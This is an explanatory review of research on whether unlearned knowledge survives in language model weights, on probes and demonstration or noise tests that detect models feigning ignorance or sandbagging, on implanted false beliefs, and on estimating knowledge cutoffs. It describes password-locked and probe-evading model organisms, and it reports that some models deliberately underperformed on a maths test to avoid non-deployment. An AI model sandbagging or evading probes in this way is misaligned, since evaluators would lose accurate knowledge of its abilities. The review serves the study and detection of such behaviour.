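Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private details, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. Training a new model without the unwanted text would achieve this but is usually too expensive. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes four common alternatives.

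| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Reverses normal training, so the unwanted text becomes less probable |
| Negative preference optimisation | Treats the unwanted text as an example to avoid, while keeping the model close to its original state |
| Task vector | Trains a copy heavily on the unwanted text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model |
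| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes the activations for unwanted text in random directions |

Developers often combine the first two with ordinary training on other text, to preserve the rest of the model's abilities.

Models often recover seemingly unlearned knowledge when they are trained again. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six variants of unlearning to Yi-6B, an open model, to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to as low as 58.2%, but one pass of training on the removed material brought it back to roughly 76–79%. After many removal requests in a row, some models also lost their general abilities but still recovered. Harsher settings caused permanent damage.

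This recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the researchers trained the model on the material it was supposed to have forgotten, so some of the improvement may have been new learning. Xu and colleagues found that training on other material also restored performance, but more slowly.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights by training the model on some of those facts and testing it on the others. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some does not help the model guess the rest. For example, knowing the dates of other events does not reveal whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the model recovers that date after training on the others, the information must still have been in its weights.

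They tested gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. Each test used 628 multiple-choice questions for training and 157 for testing. The recovery rate is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, such as the dates of historical events, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge.

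The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 53%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered 28 of the 35 percentage points above chance, or about 80%. This lower figure is still strong evidence that most of the information had survived.

The same correction matters more for random birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model through further training before unlearning. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. In a separate check, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, a recovery rate below 35% is about what a model with no knowledge of them would achieve. Unlearning may have removed most of these facts, or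 hidden them too well for this test to detect. Tests on recently added facts can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from a model's original training.

Some knowledge returns without any training. Zhang and colleagues identified the words in a question that had most influenced the original model's correct answer, then added an instruction to focus on those words. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51% of answers about news articles and 31% about the Harry Potter books, compared with 34% and 15% for the study's baseline. But the procedure tries many combinations of keywords, so the model gets several chances to guess.

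### The form of the training sentences

If recovery simply measured what a model retains, the choice of harmless training text should matter little. Earlier work found that text on the same topic as the removed knowledge restored it best. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute much of that result to unequal amounts of training, because the sets of related text were larger and gave the model more updates. When they allowed the same number of updates for each set and compared the best results, most of the advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as text about the character.

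Yoon and colleagues then compared the effects of topic and sentence form, using a public set of questions about invented authors. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten authors and tested whether it could still give some of their full names, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One training set contained other facts about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

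Training on the questions about different authors consistently restored more of the missing names than training on other facts about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions brought names back within a few updates, while the other facts brought back none. The unlearning had evidently suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the names themselves, so the names returned once training restored the phrase.

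The recovered names must have remained in the weights. The second training set never mentioned them, and an answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, which a model could hardly guess from a birthplace and date. But the speed of recovery depended largely on whether the training sentences matched the form of the questions, so a slow recovery may only mean that the tester chose the wrong sentences.

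Sentence form can cause false positives when scoring is less strict. Many studies score a model's answer by how many words it shares with the original. A model that relearns the stock phrase but gives the wrong name will gain points on this measure without recovering the fact.

Yoon and colleagues also reduced recovery by rewriting the questions in many different forms before unlearning, so that the model could no longer satisfy the training by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, training the model on the questions about other authors did not bring the names back. The unlearning may have removed the names, or it may only have stopped this particular training from recovering them.

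### A model that never knew

Testers can control for most of these alternatives by giving the same training to a similar model that never learned the material. Suppose an unlearned model's accuracy rises from 30% to 70% after further training, while the comparison model's rises from 28% to 62%. The comparison model gained 34 percentage points by learning the question format, the subject or the answers themselves, so only the other 6 points of the unlearned model's 40-point gain are evidence of earlier knowledge.

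In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this subtraction using the same invented authors as Yoon and colleagues. They retrain an unlearned model on questions about some of the removed authors and test it on the others. They give the same training to a model that never saw any of the removed authors, and subtract its rate of recovered answers from the unlearned model's. They score answers by shared words, so learning stock phrases during retraining can raise a model's score. The comparison model can learn those phrases too, so the subtraction should remove much of that effect.

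The researchers also examined 398 unlearned models, covering eight methods, for internal traces of the removed knowledge. When a model did not name an author in its answer, they checked whether part of the name was among the ten words that its middle and later layers most strongly supported. They scaled the results so that a model that had never seen the authors scored 0 and the original model scored 1. The median unlearned model scored 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models showed more access to the names than the model that had never seen the authors.

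Models with higher scores generally recovered in fewer updates (a correlation of −0.70) and recovered more answers beyond the comparison model's gain (0.35). Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the second correlation was only 0.18. The scores also barely predicted which individual facts would return, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.56. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. If so, the recovery of some facts is weak evidence of whether the model still holds any other particular fact.

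Not every unlearned model recovered the knowledge. Song and colleagues used a separate test, which swaps activations between models, to estimate how thoroughly each model had lost it.

| Unlearning method | Answers recovered after shallow removal | Answers recovered after deep removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training | 80.0% | 2.5% |
| RMU | 69.5% | 0.0% |

The same method can therefore leave most of the knowledge recoverable or almost none of it, depending on how a developer applies it. Training a model to lower the internal score reduced it from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers recovered rose from 28% to 39%, so the training had hidden the traces without removing the knowledge.

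Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the difference lies in the weights. They trained a new model with random weights to copy the outputs of the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, unlike the earlier model that had learned Korean before being trained to match the same outputs. They then used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean in a model that knew it, and trained new models to copy the outputs of the resulting models. The copies relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

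The comparison model has to receive the same training text, number of updates and learning rate. Deeb and Roger also warn that some developers deliberately make their models hard to retrain, so slow relearning can result from that protection. They tested one such model, and after trying many more training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original.

A tester without such a comparison model can teach the tested model invented facts of the same form, as Zhou did, and compare how quickly it learns the invented and real facts. But real facts can be easier to learn because they fit with other things the model has learned. A model may quickly learn where a real scientist was born because it has already learned the scientist's nationality and language, even if it never saw the birthplace. It has no related facts about an invented person, so this comparison can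 overestimate what the model retains.

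## Models made to feign ignorance: does recognition show through?

A model that feigns ignorance may give the same output as one that doesn't know, but the right answer may still cause a different reaction inside it than wrong answers do. Psychologists have long used this idea to test crime suspects, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts it to language models. Researchers check such tests on model organisms, which are models they deliberately build to hide an ability.

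### The concealed information test on people

The concealed information test uses bodily responses to detect whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. The best-known polygraph (lie detector) tests instead ask suspects directly whether they committed it, but no bodily response is specific to lying, and an innocent suspect may be as tense as a guilty one. In the concealed information test, as Ben-Shakhar (2012) explains in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, the examiner asks multiple-choice questions about the crime, such as whether the thief took a gold watch or a diamond ring. One option is true, and an innocent person would find the others equally plausible. People who recognise the true detail tend to sweat slightly more when they hear it, and their breathing and heart rate slow. If a suspect consistently responds more strongly to the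 true details, the examiner infers that the suspect knows about the crime.

This design limits false accusations. With five options per question, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of responding most strongly to the true detail. The chance of doing so on at least four of six questions is 1.7%.

The test works well in laboratories. In 1959, the psychologist David Lykken had volunteers commit mock crimes, and the test identified 88% of them without wrongly accusing anyone. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a later analysis of many studies that found an average hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, false alarms were also rare, at 2% and 5%, but the test missed 42% and 20% of the guilty suspects. Ben-Shakhar points out that the police asked each suspect only two or so questions,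 straight after another polygraph test, which may have dulled the responses.

The test also depends on what suspects remember and what they have heard. One or two weeks after a mock crime, people no longer responded to some minor details, such as a picture on the wall, but still responded to central ones, such as the weapon. Innocent people who have learned the details from the news or the police can look guilty. In one study, the test wrongly flagged half of these people even after the researchers reworded the questions to reduce this problem.

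Some people can also beat the test on purpose. When participants in a brain-scanning study tried to, accuracy fell from 100% to 33%. Their success depends on the task. In *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements*, attempts to beat the test lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.57 on one task, but the AUC on another task was still 0.96.

The examiner doesn't always need to know the true detail. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) told some of their 81 participants where an imaginary terrorist attack would take place, then showed everyone a dot moving across a map. Only the informed participants sweated more and breathed less as the dot passed the target. A similar test on a language model could reveal which answer the model favours, even if the tester doesn't know the correct one.

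### Reading the recognised answer inside a model

Dingeto's method, the Probe of Internal Recognition, replaces sweat and breathing with the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. It works as follows:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. Give the model each question with its answer options, and record its activations at the last token of every option.
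3. Subtract the average activations for the wrong options from those for the right one, and average the result over all the questions. This gives the recognition direction.
4. For a new question, measure how far each option's activations point in that direction. The option with the highest score is the recognised answer.

In symbols, the recognition direction is

w = average over known questions of [x(correct) − average of x(wrong options)]

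where x(option) is the list of activations for an option at one layer. The score is

r(option) = x(option) · w

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this invented example uses two. Suppose w is (2, −1) and the model answers C.

| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 5 |
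| C (the model's answer) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2 |

The recognised answer is B, although the model chose C.

Dingeto tested the method on models that hid answers in several ways. Some followed an instruction to deceive. Others were trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger or password. One had gone through circuit-breaking, a safety method meant to interrupt harmful answers. The table shows how often the recognised answer was correct on questions the model knew and on questions it did not know. Guessing would give 0.25.

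| How the model hid its answers | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive, eight models | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Training to answer wrongly, Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Training to imitate a weaker model, Gemma 2 9B | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locking by other researchers, Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-breaking by other researchers, Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | about 0.30 |

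The figures for unknown questions may exceed 0.25 because Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options. The unknown questions therefore probably include some that the model partly knew.

The method needs little data. In Gemma 2 9B, a direction based on ten known questions identified the hidden answer 82% of the time. A direction taken from one set of exam questions worked almost as well on other sets. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and weak near the output, where the model selects the answer it will give.

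To test whether the model uses this direction, Dingeto added it to the activations for a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when Dingeto added random directions. Adding a direction that favours the option's letter in the output had no effect. The recognition direction therefore influences the model's choice, although adding it usually didn't alter the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model needs this direction to recognise an answer.

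### From a recognised answer to an accusation

A wrong answer is suspicious if the model recognises a different one. Dingeto measures this with a divergence score:

D = highest recognition score − recognition score of the answer given

In the example, D is 5 − 2 = 3. It would be 0 if the model had answered B. D should be high when a model hides an answer and low when it doesn't know one. The table shows how well D separated these two cases, compared with a detector that used only the model's output probabilities.

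| Model | AUC of divergence score | AUC of output detector | AUC of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly | 0.72 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The output detector did well on the last two models because they gave their false answers with low confidence. In a separate test, Dingeto compared honest and deceptive answers to the same questions. As the deceptive answers became more confident, the output detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the divergence score's AUC stayed near 0.95. Reading the activations is therefore most useful when a model gives false answers confidently.

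For this detector, Dingeto calculated the recognition direction from a copy of the model saved before the model was trained to hide answers. A developer can use such a copy to check whether someone has tampered with a released model, but outside testers rarely have one. If a model learned to feign ignorance during its original training, there may be no earlier copy that has the same knowledge and answers honestly.

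Unlearning had a very different effect from concealment. Dingeto applied RMU, an unlearning method from the previous section, to Gemma 2 9B. The share of correct answers that the model recognised fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity, the share fell to 0.34 for that subject, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. In unlearned versions of Qwen2.5 7B made by other researchers, the share also fell close to the level for unknown questions.

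Dingeto treats such a fall as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but accepts that further training might bring some of it back. This evidence is weak for RMU, because RMU disrupts the activations that the probe reads, and Deeb and Roger recovered most older facts after RMU by retraining. The probe may detect whether a model can currently use an answer, but the weights could still store the answer when the result is negative.

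Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the probe. The share of correct answers recognised fell to 0.34, compared with 0.31 for questions the model didn't know the answer to. When given its trigger, the model could still answer 71% of questions correctly. The other results therefore apply only to models not trained to evade the probe.

That model's answers still revealed what it knew. Without the trigger, it answered only 11% of the known questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have used information about the right answers to avoid them. Ben-Shakhar describes a similar test for people who deny knowing something. The examiner asks them to guess repeatedly, because people who know the answer find it hard to guess at random. A score well below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score at or above chance is not evidence of honesty.

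### What a belief probe may be reading

The Probe of Internal Recognition is one of many methods meant to detect what a model treats as true. On new material, any of these methods may instead detect something else that correlated with truth in its training examples.

A probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give, rather than whether the model recognizes the right one. If a model always lies on questions with two options, such a probe can find the right answer by choosing the other option. Dingeto found that a probe could score 98.5% this way, but fell to chance when it was trained on honest answers and tested on lies. The recognition direction passed the same test. Using four options also helps, because knowing which wrong answer a model will give doesn't reveal the right one.

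The probe may also respond to how well an answer fits the question. For open trivia questions, Dingeto built the list of options from the model's own answers, given with and without pressure to hide them. The probe found the hidden answer 74% of the time and a text-only method found it 68%, so most of the probe's success could have come from the wording. On exam questions, the text-only method found only 30% of the hidden answers, compared with 82% for the probe.

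A probe that detects the right answer doesn't show whether the model is hiding it. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on about 1,700 questions, without training or telling any of them to conceal answers. On average, a probe ranked the correct answer above a wrong one in 40% more pairs than the best method based on the model's outputs did. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, partly because Llama was better at judging whether an answer was true when the researchers asked it directly. Some knowledge that seems hidden when a model is asked one type of question therefore appears when it is asked another.

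These gaps make accusations of feigned ignorance risky, because an ordinary model can recognise an answer that it fails to produce. Gekhman and colleagues also had each model answer every question 1,000 times and used the probe to pick the best answer, but this raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

A probe's reading can also depend on what the prompt states. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one version they stated the false fact in a persuasive prompt, and in another they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true. They then applied a standard truth probe trained on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. With both methods, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the true one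 as false, except when the false fact was very implausible.

However, models that had only read the false fact in a prompt often abandoned it when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it, while models trained on the documents usually kept it. The standard probe therefore couldn't distinguish claims a model would defend from claims it was temporarily going along with.

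Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and searched for any probe direction that separated false statements from true ones, including on topics left out of the search. This exposed most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all the false events dated after the model's training cutoff. The model may still have believed the implanted facts that the probe separated from genuine knowledge, because the probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

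Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a model's middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly when Qwen3-8B processed a false fact stated in its prompt than when the prompt contained no fact. The standard probe in the earlier study, by contrast, classified most such facts as true. The two studies used different models, prompts and facts, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but an auditor could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

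Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any fact placed there as true, even one it had never seen. The share of answers that relied on an unseen fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. After this training, the lens no longer showed signs that the model registered the facts as false. But the model gave up these facts more easily under pressure than models trained on a single fact did, so the lens result doesn't mean it believed them as firmly.

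Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for relying on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. Measured belief rose further, but they warn that the measure became less trustworthy because it was so similar to what they had rewarded. Likewise, if a developer trains a model until it passes a test for feigned ignorance, a pass is weaker evidence that the model is honest.

Other work raises similar doubts about what truth probes measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that these probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. It also found a direction, almost unrelated to the one for truth, that distinguishes falsehoods people believed in a particular era from other falsehoods. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance, which would make probes less reliable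 on unfamiliar wording.

Further training can also change what a probe's direction means. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a precaution. The researchers fit probes to an unmodified model and check them on a type of statement not used in fitting. They then apply the same probes to the modified models and measure how much the readings drift.

### Giving the model a correct demonstration

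A tester can also try to expose a hidden ability without looking inside the model, by training it on a correct solution. One example should help little if the model lacks the ability, but its score may suddenly recover if it has been hiding the ability. This test measures recovery across a whole task, whereas the relearning tests in the previous section measure recovery of particular facts.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners studied models made to feign ignorance. Their main game used five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Without the password, Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on computer security challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, although two had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

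The auditors first read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust them because they also reacted to harmless habits of phrasing in other models. The auditors concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Changing the prompt also misled them, because honest models sometimes improved more than Cedar, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses.

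In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. They trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus, solving a test question, and kept the version that improved the most.

| Model | What it was hiding | Effect of one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Ability on many tasks | Performed better than with its password on every task |
| Oak | Ability on security challenges | Gained about 35 percentage points on them |
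| Baobab | Nothing | Gained 10 points on hard science questions |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the auditors' honest comparison model) | Nothing | Gained 10 points on part of a reasoning benchmark |

This raised the auditors' probability that Cedar had been sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But they still suspected Baobab because of its improvement. They also ran out of time to train Oak on the security challenges, so the researchers discovered its large gain only after the game.

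The size of a recovery can also be misleading. Oak's password raised its score on the security challenges by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain wasn't hidden ability that the password could reveal. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Keeping the best of several trained versions exaggerates improvement, since some versions score higher by chance. A tester can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of questions and measuring it on another.

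The auditors hoped that a demonstration on one task would restore hidden abilities on others. Cedar gained 17 points on the security challenges after training on a science question, but Oak, which hid only one ability, showed almost no transfer. The honest comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning questions after a coding demonstration, so transfer didn't distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones.

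Restoring an ability is therefore easier than proving that a model was hiding it. A tester who only needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous can train it on a demonstration and use the higher score, whatever the reason for the improvement. To show that the model was sandbagging, the tester must compare it with an honest model of similar ability, and the auditors' comparison model was much weaker than the models it was meant to resemble.

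### Adding noise to the weights

Writing good demonstrations takes expertise, and for some tasks nobody can provide one. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that needs none. They added small random numbers to a model's weights and gradually increased their size. This should make an honest model worse, but in a model that is hiding an ability, it may disrupt the hiding before it damages the ability. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and recorded

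improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A model that rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. The table compares honest and underperforming versions in several of their experiments. It also includes the average for Cedar and Oak, which the UK team tested with a similar method after the auditing game.

| Model and task | Honest | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, general exam questions, told to underperform | 1.06 | 1.52 |
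| Llama 3 8B, questions on dangerous knowledge, told to underperform | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3 medium, school science, told to underperform | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, questions on dangerous knowledge, password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Cedar and Oak, average over tasks | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Tice and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these ratios, and it was 96% accurate at identifying underperforming versions of models left out of its training. They argue that the ratios are distinctive enough for a tester to use without an honest model for comparison. The UK team's results for Cedar and Oak give little support for this, because noise sometimes raised the models' scores even when they had their passwords, and the results with and without passwords overlapped.

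The ratio also depends heavily on the starting score. A model that starts at 80% can't have a ratio above 1.25, however much it is hiding. Phi-3 medium must have started below 10% to reach a ratio of 10.29. On questions with four options, noise that only made its answers random would have more than doubled its score, to about 25%. A starting score that far below chance is suspicious even before noise is added. The method is more useful when a model starts well above chance and noise raises its score further, but even then a small improvement may not mean the model was hiding anything.

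### Ignorance that nobody trained into a model

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had trained or told to underperform. Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large without any such instruction. They adapted the setting from an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 had underperformed. The prompt encouraged the model to do its best on a maths test, but in one of the files it opened, a developer had written that the model would not be deployed if it scored too well. Mistral Large answered 67% of 30 school maths problems correctly, while two versions of it with added noise answered all 30 correctly.

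This is closer to spontaneous sandbagging, but the note still gave the model a reason to underperform, and the researchers made sure it read the note before every question. The model also wrote in its reasoning that it was answering incorrectly to stay below the threshold, so a tester could have caught it by reading that. The two successful noisy versions didn't mention the note. The noise may therefore have restored their scores by making them ignore the note, which might not work on a model whose underperformance doesn't depend on the prompt.

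The UK team gives reasons why a model that underperforms because of a goal it acquired in training could be easier or harder to catch than Cedar and Oak. Cedar and Oak learned directly when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that has to work out when to hide an ability might reveal its plan in its reasoning. It might also represent itself more clearly as deceptive, which could make probes more accurate. But a single demonstration, which may be enough to unlock a password-locked model, may not unlock a model with such a goal. The team studied only ten models across a practice game and the main game, so it couldn't estimate how often any method would succeed.

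With a released model, the tester also has no password to reveal the model's true ability. A model that improves after a demonstration may have been sandbagging, may have learned the answer format, or may have recovered something it could not previously recall. Its reaction to the demonstration can look the same in all three cases.

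## Observing released models: benchmarks, dates and knowledge cutoffs

Outsiders testing a released model such as GPT-5 or Claude usually have neither its training data nor a comparable model with a known training history to check their conclusions against. They rely instead on dates, comparisons with other models, and whether the model can reproduce text that would be hard to guess.

A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its developer finished training it, so dates help show what it could have known. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as a strict upper limit on how recent a model's knowledge can be, as long as the developer doesn't later change the weights or add newer information to the model's standing instructions. The developer's stated knowledge cutoff is less reliable. Developers publish it to warn users about outdated answers, and a model's knowledge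 may extend a few months past it.

### Dating a model's knowledge from news questions

*LLMLagBench* estimates cutoffs from 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week. One question is who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for dates when the average score falls abruptly.

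| Model | Cutoff the developer states | When scores fell | Refusals in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 6.5% at first, 77.0% at the end |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 28.7%, 46.8%, 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 5.9%, 32.2% |

Grok-4's scores fell when expected from its developer's stated cutoff, although the cutoff in the model's own output was a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4's scores first fell almost two years before its stated cutoff. The benchmark's creators suggest that Claude's main training data ended in early 2023 and that later additions were patchier.

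Some of Claude's low scores may also reflect caution. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about 2023 and 2024, and the prompt encouraged this by telling models not to speculate. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers shows where caution might have lowered the scores, but not what Claude would have answered.

### Questions that contain only a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, wanted to know whether a model that appears to predict share prices is remembering them. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The prompt contained no news, so any knowledge behind the answer had to come from training. Their measure, lookahead propensity, is the probability that the model commits to a direction:

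lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

For example, Kodak announced a large government loan on 28 July 2020, and its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across companies, the average propensity fell almost to zero in 2024, the first year after Llama's stated cutoff.

To test whether these memories affect forecasts, Gao and colleagues also had the model forecast share prices from news headlines. They then fitted the equation

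outcome = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

A positive d means the forecasts are more informative about companies and dates that the model seems to remember. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the forecast went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the propensity was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. In a second application, the model predicted companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors, and the increase was about 12%. Neither effect was statistically significant after the cutoff.

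That last result is weaker confirmation than it seems. After the cutoff, the propensity is close to zero for almost every company, so there is little variation for estimating d. Before the cutoff, d could also be positive if widely reported events have clearer headlines. The questions without headlines provide better evidence, because there the difference P(up) − P(down) predicted returns by itself, and only where the propensity was high.

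A model can also commit to a direction without remembering anything. Jia adapted the measure for *HindsightBench* by asking models the same question many times and counting how often they named a direction. For months before its cutoff, Llama 3.1 8B named one about 95% of the time, but the direction was right in only 50% of months, no better than guessing. A tester should therefore check whether the answers are correct before treating commitment as recall.

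### Real, hidden and false dates

*HindsightBench*, which Jia published in July 2026, tests whether a date changes how a model interprets economic data. It uses monthly snapshots of the American economy from January 2005 to June 2026, containing only figures available at the time. For each snapshot, a model writes eight hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. Jia ran four versions of the task on 15 models from seven developers:

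| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Revealed | The data, the real date and other context that helps to identify the period |
| Date only | The data and the real date |
| Hidden | The data without the date or identifying context |
| False | The data with a date 66 months away from the real one |

The measure compares 11 crisis months (from the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the COVID pandemic and the 2022 fall in markets) with 36 months from calm years. Suppose a model that is given the date makes pessimistic predictions 60% of the time for crisis months and 30% for calm ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the gap is 10 points when the date is hidden, the date effect is 20 points. The economic data are the same whether or not the date is shown, so the difference must come from what the model associates with the date.

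Besides the six 2026 models mentioned earlier, four of the five models from 2025 showed a statistically significant effect. The significant effects ranged from 14 to 42 points. None of the three 2024 models with usable results showed one. For months that came after a model's knowledge ended, adding the date changed the share of pessimistic predictions by no more than about seven points.

The false dates give clearer evidence that models draw on memories of a period. Jia scored the same predictions twice, grouped by their real dates and then by their false ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when grouped by the false dates. The model made pessimistic predictions for data labelled with crisis dates, whatever the data contained. Although models struggle to ignore later events when told to, they readily treated false dates as real.

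This reaction shows that a model knows about a period, but not necessarily that it knows a particular outcome. A model can also have the knowledge without showing the reaction. Llama 3.1 70B correctly recalled the market's direction in 68% of months, and this recall stopped at the model's stated cutoff, but the date had no detectable effect on its predictions.

A tester can easily misidentify the cause of a reaction. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 33.8 points larger with the revealed version than with the hidden one, but more than half of that increase came from the identifying context and the rest from the date. Without the date-only version, a tester would have attributed the whole increase to the date.

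### Effective cutoffs

Jia defines a model's effective cutoff as the last month for which it names a direction in more than 10% of attempts. Twelve models recalled outcomes better than chance, and their effective cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Developers had stated cutoffs for seven of them.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Effective cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | 8 months earlier |
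| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months earlier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months earlier |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month later |

One likely reason for the early cutoffs is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so training data collected up to December will contain much less about November than about the previous spring. An effective cutoff therefore indicates when a model's useful knowledge of a subject fades, though the training data may continue for months afterwards.

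The difference matters when testers use events after a fixed date as examples of things no model could know. With the dates hidden, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the year for 11 of 16 snapshots from February 2025 onwards. This is weak evidence of skilled inference, because nine of the 17 months in that period fell before its effective cutoff. For the later months, it was right for three of eight snapshots.

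The exact cutoff depends on the threshold. For nine of the twelve models, varying the threshold between 5% and 20% changed the cutoff by at most a month, but for Kimi-K2.6 it changed by up to nine months. Changing the randomness of sampling moved another cutoff by four months.

The way a provider runs a model can affect the date effect even more. Providers often store a model's weights with fewer bits per number, a process called quantisation, to save memory. Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of precision:

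| Bits per weight | Date effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| 8 | 19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| 16 | 5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

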